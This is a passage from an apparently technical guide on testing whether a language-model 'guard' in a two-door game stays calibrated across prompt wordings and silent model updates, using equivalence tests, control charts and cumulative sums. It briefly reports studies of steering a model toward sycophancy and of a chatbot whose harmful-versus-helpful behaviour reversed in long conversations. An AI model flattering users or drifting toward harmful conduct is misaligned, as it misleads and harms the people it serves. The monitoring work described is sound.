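The last three rows also show how strongly the guard responds to the value of the goods. At the right rate, the odds of door 1 are v₁/v₂, so the log-odds should rise one for one with ln(v₁/v₂). Suppose the uncorrected guard watches door 1 at a rate of 0.88 when the goods are worth 3 and 1, and at 0.83 when they are worth the same. Its log-odds fall by 0.41 when they should fall by 1.10. The offset of −0.89 brings the first rate to its target of 0.75, but it lowers the second only to 0.67, which is still above the target of 0.50.

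Lowering the temperature to 0.37 would increase the difference from 0.41 to 1.10, and adding a new offset of −4.28 after the temperature would then bring both rates to their targets. But the lower temperature would also increase every difference between wordings. Two wordings that were 0.61 apart would be 1.65 apart. This correction therefore makes the guard respond properly to the values but also makes it more sensitive to the wording.

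Changing a prize can change one player's equilibrium rate without changing the other's. In the game that Foster studied, raising Row's prize for a match on Top leaves Row's equilibrium rate at one half but should make Column choose Left less often. As that prize rises from two to four to eight times the base amount, Column's rate should fall from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. For four of the six models, Column's rate fell at the first increase but changed by less than three percentage points at the second. Multiplying every prize by ten, which should change nothing, moved no model's average by more than 4.4 percentage points, so a test that only scaled the prizes would have missed the models' main failure.

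In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) also tested both kinds of change, because "constancy alone is uninformative". Dixon gave two small OpenAI models evidence about which of three states held, then converted their token probabilities into probabilities of the states. Contradictory evidence shifted the token probabilities by an average TV of 0.174 in one model and 0.258 in the other, and the state estimates moved in the right direction in 96% and 100% of runs. An irrelevant administrative sentence shifted the token probabilities by 0.047 and 0.072, more than a quarter as much. These averages come from only 12 scenarios per model and concern estimates rather than actions. Still, if the guard's rate shifted by 0.047, it would use up nearly all of a tolerance of 0.05, and a shift of 0.072 would exceed it.

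### Which rewordings matter

Ordinary paraphrases often have little effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models to choose between protecting a living subject and an object, such as a dog in a raincoat and an unframed watercolour, both out in the rain. Another model rewrote the prompts, and 262 of 285 rewrites passed screening. Four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they chose to protect the living subject. In Dixon's tests, the estimates stayed within a preset margin after paraphrasing in 94% and 100% of runs.

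The story around a decision may also matter little. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) recast abstract games as a chief executive's financial decisions, and its qualitative findings stayed the same. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) compared nine open models' preferences among flights, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the wording did. Neither result shows that rewording a prompt keeps the rates within a tolerance of 0.05, because qualitative findings can stay the same even when rates change by a fairly large amount.

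Other rewordings have large effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose option B in 4.3% of answers to one version and 68.8% to the other. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same risks as gains or as losses. In conversational prompts, switching between the two changed the category of the model's recommendation 34% of the time, with rates ranging from 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57% for GPT-4o-mini. Repeated runs of the same prompt varied much less.

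The likely difference is that switching from gains to losses redirects the reader's attention, while paraphrasing the dog and the watercolour does not. If so, a test that only swaps synonyms will make calibration look more robust than it is. The guard's test should include one version that describes the goods the guard saves and another that describes the goods the thief steals.

The order of the prompt's parts is also worth testing separately. When Dixon put the evidence before the definitions of the states instead of after them, the share of runs within the margin fell to 71% and 81%. Changes to spacing and punctuation are a much weaker test. Jang and colleagues asked four models five open-ended survey questions, such as which city the respondent lived in, and drew a different version of the prompt for each call. On average, varying the spacing and punctuation raised the entropy of the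 answers by only 0.01 nats, while paraphrasing raised it by 0.98 nats, so different paraphrases often led to different answers.

A prompt's subject matter can affect calibration in ways that are hard to predict. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models describe simulated probabilities with phrases such as "very likely". They placed the same numbers in six settings, including floods, cancer, gambling and hikes to see the northern lights. They scored calibration by how reliably a model used stronger phrases for higher numbers. The setting changed most models' scores, but no setting was consistently better or worse, and neither the stakes nor the number of people affected explained the differences. Stating the key numbers, instead of having the model infer them from a list of samples, reduced the variation between settings but did not improve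 calibration.

GPT-5.4 was the exception. It scored 0.96 for describing likelihood, and the setting hardly affected it. It also chose the same phrase every time it saw the same input, which suits describing a probability, but a guard needs to vary its actions. The same model had an average TV of 0.29 when Jang and colleagues asked it to sample, so stability across contexts doesn't imply that a model can choose actions at set rates. The guard still needs testing in each context, because a good result with a warehouse prompt would not predict the result with a museum prompt.

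Some apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the parser. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and found that rigid answer matching and log-likelihood scoring caused much of the variation, which shrank substantially when another model judged the answers. If a new wording leads the guard to write "I'd go with the first door", a strict parser will reject the reply, so the tester should compare the number of invalid replies between wordings.

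### A fine-tuned model under four wordings

Researchers can also train a model to sample, then test whether it has learned the task or only the training prompt. Chandar Research Lab trained 12 open models on identically worded requests for exactly one random number from a named distribution. Soft-target training used the right probability of each possible next token, while hard-target training used numbers drawn from the target distribution as example answers.

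The lab then compared four versions of the request, all specifying the same distribution and parameters. The first used the training wording, the second put the parameters in JSON, the third added the sentence "The weather here has been mild all week" before the request, and the fourth rephrased the request as a polite question. The test used 18 of the lab's 36 held-out prompts, covering mixtures of Gaussian and Poisson distributions, a Zipf distribution (in which a few outcomes are common and most are rare) and a six-way choice with stated probabilities.

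The stated settings were 1,000 samples per prompt at temperature 1, but the results for the four versions are in logit KL, the KL divergence between the target's and the model's next-token probabilities, with the target first. The lab averaged it over the tokens of four sampled answers per prompt, then across prompts. A lower value means a closer match to the target. The table shows three of the 12 models. The spread is the highest value minus the lowest, calculated before rounding.

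| Model | Training wording | JSON | Weather sentence | Question | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 9.18 | 10.14 | 8.38 | 9.39 | 1.76 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, soft-target | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, hard-target | 0.73 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 2.46 | 2.28 | 2.33 | 1.88 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, soft-target | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
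| Llama-3.2-3B, hard-target | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 4.14 | 2.96 | 4.50 | 3.33 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, soft-target | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B, hard-target | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

For all 12 models, both trained models did better on their worst prompt version than the original did on its best. Llama-3.2-3B came closest to being an exception, with 1.39 for the trained model's worst version and 1.88 for the original's best. On the four larger models (Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B and the two largest Gemma models), results varied by at most 0.06 across prompt versions under both kinds of training. This suggests that these four models didn't learn only the training wording, since they would then have done clearly worse on the other versions.

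The weakest result was Qwen3-1.7B with hard-target training, whose error with JSON was twice its error with the question. Training made this model much more accurate under every wording, but it also increased the relative differences in error between wordings. Before training, the error under the worst wording was only about 1.2 times the error under the best. The 95% interval for the JSON result runs from 0.38 to 2.44, so a few difficult prompts may account for it.

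This is good evidence that the training carried over to the three new versions, but much weaker evidence about prompts in general, because the lab picked the versions by hand. Even if they had been a random sample of possible wordings, four passes out of four would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence. None of the versions involved a long conversation, a different system prompt or a situation from which the model had to work out the target. The rewordings also did not change any of the targets. The 18 prompts did specify different distributions, though, so a model that ignored the numbers would have scored badly.

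Beating the original model is also an easier standard than staying within a tolerance. By the same measure, a guard that watches door 1 at a rate of 0.88 has a KL of only 0.064, yet that rate is well outside a tolerance of 0.05. This KL isn't directly comparable with the logit KL of 0.34, because a number has far more possible values than a choice of door. But a logit KL of 0.34 that hardly changes with the wording shows only that the error is stable, and someone would still have to count samples to learn whether it is acceptable.

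### Moving a fitted threshold to a new prompt

Like an offset, the threshold in a system that answers only when it is confident enough is fitted under one prompt. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested what happens to such a threshold when the prompt changes. Their system gives each multiple-choice answer an uncertainty score, the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen option. It answers if the score is below the threshold and abstains otherwise. They used questions with known answers to set the threshold as high as possible while keeping an upper confidence limit on the error rate at or below 0.10.

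Researchers fitted the threshold for Qwen3-4B on school science questions with a default prompt. They then applied the same threshold to a formally worded prompt and to one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Finally, they fitted a new threshold for each prompt.

| Prompt | Error rate, old threshold | Share answered | Error rate, new threshold | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.073 | 87% | 0.073 | 87% |
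| Formal | 0.078 | 90% | 0.078 | 90% |
| Reasoning | 0.203 | 67% | 0.067 | 36% |

The formal wording made almost no difference. Under the reasoning prompt, the error rate at the old threshold was twice the permitted level. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the outputs being more uncertain, but that can't be the full explanation. If the uncertainty scores had merely risen, the old threshold would have become stricter and the error rate should have fallen. The system answered fewer questions but got a larger share of them wrong, so either the answers became worse or the scores became worse at identifying the wrong ones.

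Refitting lowered the error rate to 0.067, but it left the system answering only 36% of the questions. Salem and colleagues say a few hundred labelled examples are enough for refitting. These results come from one model, one set of questions and three prompts.

The experiment concerns confidence in answers, so its error rates can't be used to predict how far a guard's rate would move. But the same procedure applies. A number fitted under one prompt needs checking under the next, and refitting can work without retraining. Unlike refitting the threshold, refitting the guard's offset doesn't require labelled examples, because the target is known and the tester only has to measure the new rate. It also doesn't reduce the number of nights the guard works, because the guard can't abstain. A switch to step-by-step reasoning would be worse for the guard than for the threshold, because an offset has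 almost no effect by the time a reasoning model names its door.

### Choosing the wordings and holding some out

Wordings that one person writes in an afternoon tend to resemble each other. If the guard's program already has users, a random sample of their actual prompts is better, because it supports a claim about the prompts the guard will receive. Otherwise, the tester can write or generate versions for each row of the earlier table, including changes of emphasis and order as well as synonyms. Someone else should then check that each version preserves the facts, the numbers and the request. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, two authors checked every paraphrase this way before running any model.

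Before fitting anything, the tester should split the wordings into development wordings, for choosing the prompt, offset or temperature, and held-out wordings, for the final test. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* used two scenarios per domain for development and kept eight per domain, 32 in all, for testing. If the tester adjusts the offset because the guard fails on a held-out wording, that wording becomes a development wording, and the next test needs new held-out wordings.

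Holding out a whole type of change is a stricter test. If the development set contains ten paraphrases and the held-out set contains ten more in the same style, a good result shows only that the correction works for that style. Keeping every JSON version or every long conversation for the final test would show whether it works more widely. Likewise, an offset fitted with goods worth 3 and 1 should be tested on values not used in the fitting, such as 5 and 2, for which the target is 0.71.

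The number of wordings tested limits what the tester can claim. If 12 randomly sampled wordings all pass, up to 22% of the population of wordings could still fail, at 95% confidence. To claim that at most 5% fail, the tester needs 59 sampled wordings that all pass. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the number of distinct answers to a benchmark question rose with each added paraphrase, up to the limit of five, so a handful of wordings may miss some of a model's behaviour.

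If the guard answers with one token and the tester can read its probabilities, 59 wordings need only 59 calls. If the tester has to count choices, each wording needs hundreds of calls, and it may be more practical to freeze the prompt and claim calibration only for that exact text.

### The worst case, the spread and chance

An average over prompt wordings can look calibrated even when the model is miscalibrated under every wording. When Row had no reason to prefer either action in Foster's game, Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Half of the 12 prompt versions listed Top first, so on average it chose Top exactly half the time, which is the equilibrium rate. The TV of the average was 0, but the TV under each version was 0.50. When asked directly to choose an action half the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it 51% of the time on average,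 but 35% when that action was listed first and 67% when it was listed second.

An average also depends on the mix of cases. Salem and colleagues fitted one threshold to equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate then exceeded the limit of 0.10 in 47% of trials. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it stayed within the limit in every trial. A guard whose rate is right only on average over its prompts could likewise miss its target when one prompt becomes more common.

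A report should therefore give the rate under each wording, the largest TV, and the spread between the highest and lowest rates. The spread matters because two guards with the same largest TV can need different fixes. A guard whose rates run from 0.84 to 0.86 needs one new offset, but a guard whose rates run from 0.64 to 0.86 needs different corrections for different wordings.

Chance alone makes both figures look bad, even for a perfect sampler. With 12 wordings, the expected largest TV is about 1.96 standard errors, compared with 0.8 for a single wording, and the expected spread is about 3.26 standard errors. The table gives the results for a guard whose true rate is 0.75 under all 12 wordings.

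| Calls per wording | Average TV | Expected largest TV | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.07 |
| 1,600 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.035 |

With 100 calls per wording, a perfect guard would have at least one observed rate outside 0.70 to 0.80 in more than nine tests out of ten. With 400 calls, this would still happen in about one test in five. Foster compares the models' average errors with those of an exact sampler, but a worst-case error should be compared with an exact sampler's worst-case error. Foster collected only ten replies per version from the commercial models, and with that few, even a fair coin would have a largest TV of about 0.30 over 12 versions. The result for Gemma 4 is convincing because its choices were the same in every reply, which chance can't explain.

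The tester can also measure the noise directly by running the original wording in 12 batches and comparing their largest TV and spread with those of the 12 different wordings. This baseline includes any instability in the provider's service, which the formula leaves out. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that grade other models' outputs. On all four tasks, rewording reduced a model's agreement with itself by more than repeated sampling did, with average drops of between 0.034 and 0.181 on the paper's agreement score. The paper used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false alarm across the four comparisons. Noisy sampling lowered the highest agreement possible, which made the effect of wording look smaller than it was.

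If one wording looks bad, the tester should measure it again with new calls. The new measurement will probably be close to 0.75 if the first result was due to chance, but will stay near 0.85 if the wording shifts the guard to 0.85. The report should include both measurements and the number of wordings tested, since the largest TV tends to grow with that number.

Showing that the guard is calibrated takes more data than finding a fault. A perfectly calibrated guard needs about 790 calls for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test under one wording. It needs about 1,400 calls per wording, or nearly 17,000 in total, for the same chance of passing under all 12.

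## Keeping calibration when the model changes

Suppose the guard passes under all 12 wordings on 1 June, and nobody changes the prompt, the offset or the temperature afterwards. Its rate can still shift, because the tester usually doesn't control the model or the computers that run it.

### What can change behind a fixed prompt

A new release is the easiest change to notice because it usually has a new name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other changes, including fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, a new system prompt, distillation and quantization. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model may then replace the larger one. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run. All of these changes can shift the logits, and tuning can shift action probabilities a long way,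 as the scaled tuning updates described earlier showed.

Many such changes happen without a change in the model's name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on X received a version with a modified system prompt. Reportedly, rogue employees caused two of the incidents and a bad update caused the third.

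Even the same weights on the same machine can produce slightly different logits. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server rounds its sums. Zhu and Zhang tested this with an open model on their own server, with software designed to remove the effect. Repeated requests for a ranking gave different results 1.28% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, and 10.75% of the time when it was also handling eight other streams of requests.

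Zhu and Zhang sort models by how much of this a user can hold fixed:

| What the user can fix | What can still change |
|---|---|
| A model name | Weights, software, hardware and server load |
| A dated version from the provider | Software, hardware and server load |
| An own copy of the weights, with fixed software and hardware | Server load |

Some providers return a "system fingerprint" with each reply, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. In tests, the fingerprint was a poor guide to whether replies would match. OpenAI's took 19 values in one day, and replies with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than replies with different ones. DeepSeek's stayed constant, but only 88% of its repeated rankings matched. Two other providers returned no fingerprint. A tester should record the code, but a constant fingerprint does not show that the guard's rate is unchanged.

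### Noise and drift

A single repeat of an old test can't distinguish drift over time from noise. Zhu and Zhang used a single dated model version as a judge, and some of its rankings changed in a way that looked like drift, but these changes were about as common within a day as between days. A repetition over five more days gave the same result, with a median agreement of 81.5% within days and 81.0% between them. One of those days was noisier, with 78% agreement, and Zhu and Zhang recorded nothing that would have predicted it. Measuring the noise on a single day can therefore give the wrong baseline.

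Exact agreement between rankings is a strict test, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. The guard's rate changes more smoothly. Near 0.75, a shift of 0.01 in the log-odds moves the rate by only about 0.002.

Larger fluctuations also occur. Zhu and Zhang also repeated readings of a judge's probability that a solution was correct. Half of the repeats were within 0.007 of the original reading, but one in 20 differed by 0.08 or more. If the guard's token probabilities behave similarly, a single reading will usually be accurate enough but will occasionally be off by more than the 0.05 tolerance, so the tester should average several readings.

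Some work uses "drift" to mean distance from a reference rather than change over time. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people compared answers from ten models with reference answers written in advance. The models' average deviation ranged from 47% to 81%, where 0% is perfect agreement. These results don't compare answers from different dates, so they are not evidence that any model changed.

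### How often hosted models change

Chauvin and colleagues looked directly for changes over time by sending the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recording the log probabilities of the reply's first token. Each endpoint was a particular model offered by a particular company. They compared each day's average log probabilities with the previous day's, and flagged a change only if the difference was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

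They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing in a given month and 58% within a year. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that a hosting company will keep serving them the same way. None of the companies confirmed a specific change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

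A change in the log probability after the letter "x" doesn't show whether the guard's rate has moved, or by how much. But Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks would cost only $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and in experiments the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It requires an endpoint that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did so.

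A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed.

### How corrections age

A correction is fitted to one state of the model, and the clearest example of one that needed refitting comes from steering. Steering strengthens a trait, such as sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user), by changing the model's internal activations as it writes. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to do this for Qwen3-8B. They measured the trait's strength at different control settings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and used the resulting curve to find the setting for any requested score. For a sycophancy score of 60, the setting was 1.49.

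They then trained the controller further and measured the curve again. The setting for a score of 60 was now 0.87. Because the fitted curve rises with the setting, keeping the old setting would probably have made the model too sycophantic, but Jin and colleagues did not measure by how much. With new curves, the retrained controller missed its requested scores by 6.2 points on average, the same as the original controller on a different set of requests.

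The same request can need a very different setting after more training of one component. This result is not evidence about what happens when a provider updates a model, because the underlying language model stayed frozen throughout.

The guard's offset can go out of date in the same way. The offset of −0.89 suits a guard whose uncorrected rate is 0.88. Suppose an update improves the model's uncorrected rate to exactly 0.75. If nobody removes the offset, the rate falls to 0.55, and a thief who goes for door 1 makes 1.35 on average. The improved model with the old offset does worse than the original model did with no offset.

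A tester also can't assume that the next release will be closer to its target. Lee and Wang compared how well three releases of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reproduced the human relationships between questionnaires, this time on only 14 pairs.

| Release | Correlation with human results | Average error | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 13 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 13 of 14 |
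| Llama 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 10 of 14 |

The newest release did worst on all three measures, but the panel of 14 pairs is too small to rank the releases. The largest difference is only three pairs. Another model, Qwen, got the direction right for 83% of the full set of 139 pairs but only 71% of these 14. The comparison is still a reason to test each release.

### A maintenance routine

Keeping the guard calibrated takes five precautions:

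1. **Pin the version.** Use a dated model name where one exists, and log the name that the provider returns with each reply. Undated names can point to a different model from one week to the next.
2. **Keep a fixed audit set.** This is a set of prompts for repeated testing that nobody uses to fit corrections.
3. **Run a null test.** Measure how much the results vary when the model has not changed.
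4. **Record the state before and after every adjustment.** The record after the adjustment becomes the baseline for later checks.
5. **Set triggers for rechecking.** These should include a date, events such as a new version or parser, and signals such as more invalid replies or a shift in log probabilities.

Measurements recorded before an adjustment help to show when calibration failed. If the guard passed on 1 June and is out of tolerance on 1 July, every night in between is suspect. Weekly checks would narrow this to the nights since the last weekly pass.

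The guard's audit set should contain its exact prompt, several other wordings, and versions with equal and swapped values. It should also include some prompts without any correction. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why these are useful. It tests whether companies that resell access to models provide the models they advertise. The test asks simple questions with a short list of possible answers, such as choosing a random number, and compares the distribution of answers with a stored one from a trusted source.

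Miao and colleagues detected most substitutions among 16 models with five questions and 250 requests per audit, which cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. The method relies on models having favourite answers. Two models that both chose at random would be indistinguishable on such questions, so a well-corrected guard prompt may be less useful for detecting a change of model than the uncorrected one. Miao and colleagues also found that a configuration change could make an endpoint fail the audit even though the model was the same, so after a failure the tester still has to find out what changed.

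### The null test and the smallest detectable change

Kaplan's study of harmful fine-tuning included a null test in which each of 40 model versions answered the same questions twice. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero for two versions, which is the 5% expected by chance. If it had excluded zero for ten, the measurement would have been showing changes that did not exist.

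Kaplan then calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this ranged from about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer to about 11 points for one whose answers varied more. Readings of an unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so Kaplan warns against treating differences of that size as drift when the two versions ran on different servers.

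For the guard, the tester can compare two batches of calls made on the same day. With 200 calls in each, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.12, far larger than the tolerance. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 1,200 calls per batch. Suppose the guard then chooses door 1 in 905 calls in one batch and 893 in the other. The difference is 0.010, with a 90% interval from −0.019 to 0.039. Kaplan would report an equivalence bound of 0.039, because ±0.039 is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the interval.

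If the provider still offers the old release when a new one arrives, the tester should run both on the same day, interleaving their calls. Any difference between them is then unlikely to come from server load.

### A control chart for the guard

Factories have long used control charts to tell real changes from chance variation. The chart shows repeated readings together with limits that chance alone would rarely exceed. The guard makes only one real choice a night, which is too few to chart, so the tester makes 200 test calls a day. The standard error of each day's rate is

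√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031

The usual limits are three standard errors on either side of the target, or about 0.66 and 0.84. So the tester investigates if the guard chooses door 1 fewer than 132 times or more than 168 times. A guard whose probability is still 0.75 will cross a limit by chance about once a year.

If the guard's rate jumps to 0.85, the chart has about a 62% chance of flagging the change each day and usually does so within two days. If the rate rises only to 0.80, the daily chance is about 7%, and the first flag takes about two weeks on average.

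A guard with a true rate of 0.82 is outside the tolerance of 0.70 to 0.80, yet about four in five of its daily readings will fall inside these control limits. The chart is meant to detect large changes quickly, and the equivalence test is still needed to show that the guard is within tolerance.

### Catching smaller shifts with a cumulative sum

A control chart treats each day separately, so it ignores a run of readings that are all slightly high. A cumulative sum adds the readings up. Chauvin and colleagues suggest this method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, as a possible improvement on their own test.

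To detect a rise from 0.75 to 0.80, the tester looks for a change from an average of 150 choices of door 1 a day to an average of 160. The midpoint is 155. With Xₜ for the count on day t, the sum is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − 155)

It starts at 0, and the tester investigates when it reaches 20. While the guard is at its target, the sum loses 5 a day on average and keeps returning to 0. At a rate of 0.80, it gains 5 a day on average. Here is a made-up example:

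| Day | Choices of door 1 | Daily rate | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 0.785 | 2 |
| 2 | 164 | 0.820 | 11 |
| 3 | 153 | 0.765 | 9 |
| 4 | 161 | 0.805 | 15 |
| 5 | 162 | 0.810 | 22 |

No daily value comes close to the control chart's limit of 168, but the sum passes 20 on the fifth day. A second sum, which adds 145 − Xₜ each day, detects a fall. The next table compares the average time to an alarm for the control chart and for the two sums together, using a standard approximation for the sums.

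| True rate | Control chart | Cumulative sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Over a year | Over a year |
| 0.80 | About 15 days | About 5 days |
| 0.85 | 1.6 days | 1.9 days |

The cumulative sum detects the smaller shift three times as fast and the larger one slightly more slowly. A tester can run both methods on the same calls, but this produces somewhat more false alarms.

The two sums don't need the same threshold. Since a fall is worse for the guard's owner than an equal rise, the owner may want to detect it sooner. Lowering the threshold for falls from 20 to 15 would catch a fall to 0.70 about a day earlier, but would cause a false alarm roughly every six months.

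A cumulative sum will also eventually pick up small errors that don't matter. If the guard's true rate had been 0.765 from the start, well within tolerance, the upper sum would reach 20 about every ten weeks. Charting many prompts also raises the number of false alarms. With separate control charts for 12 wordings, the tester should expect about one false alarm a month.

### Responding to an alarm

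After an alarm, the tester should first check whether the parser, prompt or settings have changed. The tester should then measure the guard again with new calls, because the reading that set off the alarm is probably too extreme.

Suppose the guard's true rate has risen to 0.80 and the control chart signals a change on a day with a reading of 0.85. If the tester applies an offset large enough to lower 0.85 to 0.75, the true rate falls from 0.80 to 0.68. The thief's best average is then 0.96, compared with 0.80 if the tester had done nothing. A new measurement of several hundred calls would have given a rate close to 0.80 and a much smaller offset.

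The right response depends on what the new measurement shows:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval lies between 0.70 and 0.80 under every wording | Leave the guard alone |
| The log-odds have moved by a similar amount under every wording | Fit a new offset and measure again |
| The wordings no longer share an offset, or the rate no longer follows the values of the goods | Retrain the model, or replace it |
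| No correction works, or the model changes faster than the tester can measure it | Withdraw the model from this task |

If the interval crosses a limit, the result is inconclusive, and the tester needs a larger sample before choosing. Until then, the guard shouldn't keep working with an uncertain rate. A random number generator can choose the door instead, so withdrawing the model for even a few days causes almost no disruption. A simulated voter is harder to withdraw because the alternative may be an older version of the model or a new survey of real people.

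Retraining fixes more than an offset can, but it also changes the guard more. A retrained guard is a new model, so it needs the full set of tests under every wording and a new baseline for its charts.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, automate a similar choice for a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Their rule leaves the model unchanged when the borrowers' characteristics have changed little. After a moderate change, it recalibrates the predicted probabilities only if they have become inaccurate. After a severe change, it retrains the model and also recalibrates it if its performance has fallen.

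They compared four policies on loans issued from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the average yearly change in that error plus the yearly change in how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. Cost is 5 units for each retraining and 1 for each recalibration.

| Policy | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
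| Never intervene | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Follow the rule | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Compared with no recalibration, recalibrating every year reduced the average error but made the system less stable. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that the yearly corrections overreacted to short-term noise. Another possible cause is that the corrections were out of date, since each was based on the previous year's loans.

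The evidence for their rule is weaker than it looks in the table. They chose its thresholds using the same nine years of data they evaluated it on, and the uncertainty intervals for volatility overlap across all four policies. The system was also a conventional classifier with known outcomes, so the figures don't apply to language models.

### Why constant adjustment makes matters worse

Overreacting to noise can push the guard off target. Suppose its true rate is exactly at the target of 0.75, and a tester adjusts it after every 200 calls to cancel the full difference between that day's reading and the target. If the first reading is 0.78, the extra 0.03 is due to chance, but the tester lowers the true rate to 0.72. The next adjustment removes that error but adds a new one from the next day's noise.

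The true rate would have stayed constant if left alone, but it now varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.031. On about 10% of days, it differs from the target by more than the 0.05 tolerance. A thief who can keep track of the current rate makes about 0.80 on average instead of 0.75. The daily readings also become more scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.043, so the tester may conclude that the guard is unstable and needs still more adjustment.

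Correcting only part of each difference reduces the damage. If the tester removes one fifth of it each day, the noise gives the true rate a standard deviation of only 0.010, so the guard almost never leaves its tolerance. A real shift of 0.05 would shrink to about 0.016 after five days. Partial correction can suit a model that drifts slowly and continually, if the tester logs every new setting. For a model that stays the same for months and then changes suddenly, it is better to wait for an alarm, measure again with new calls, and make one adjustment.
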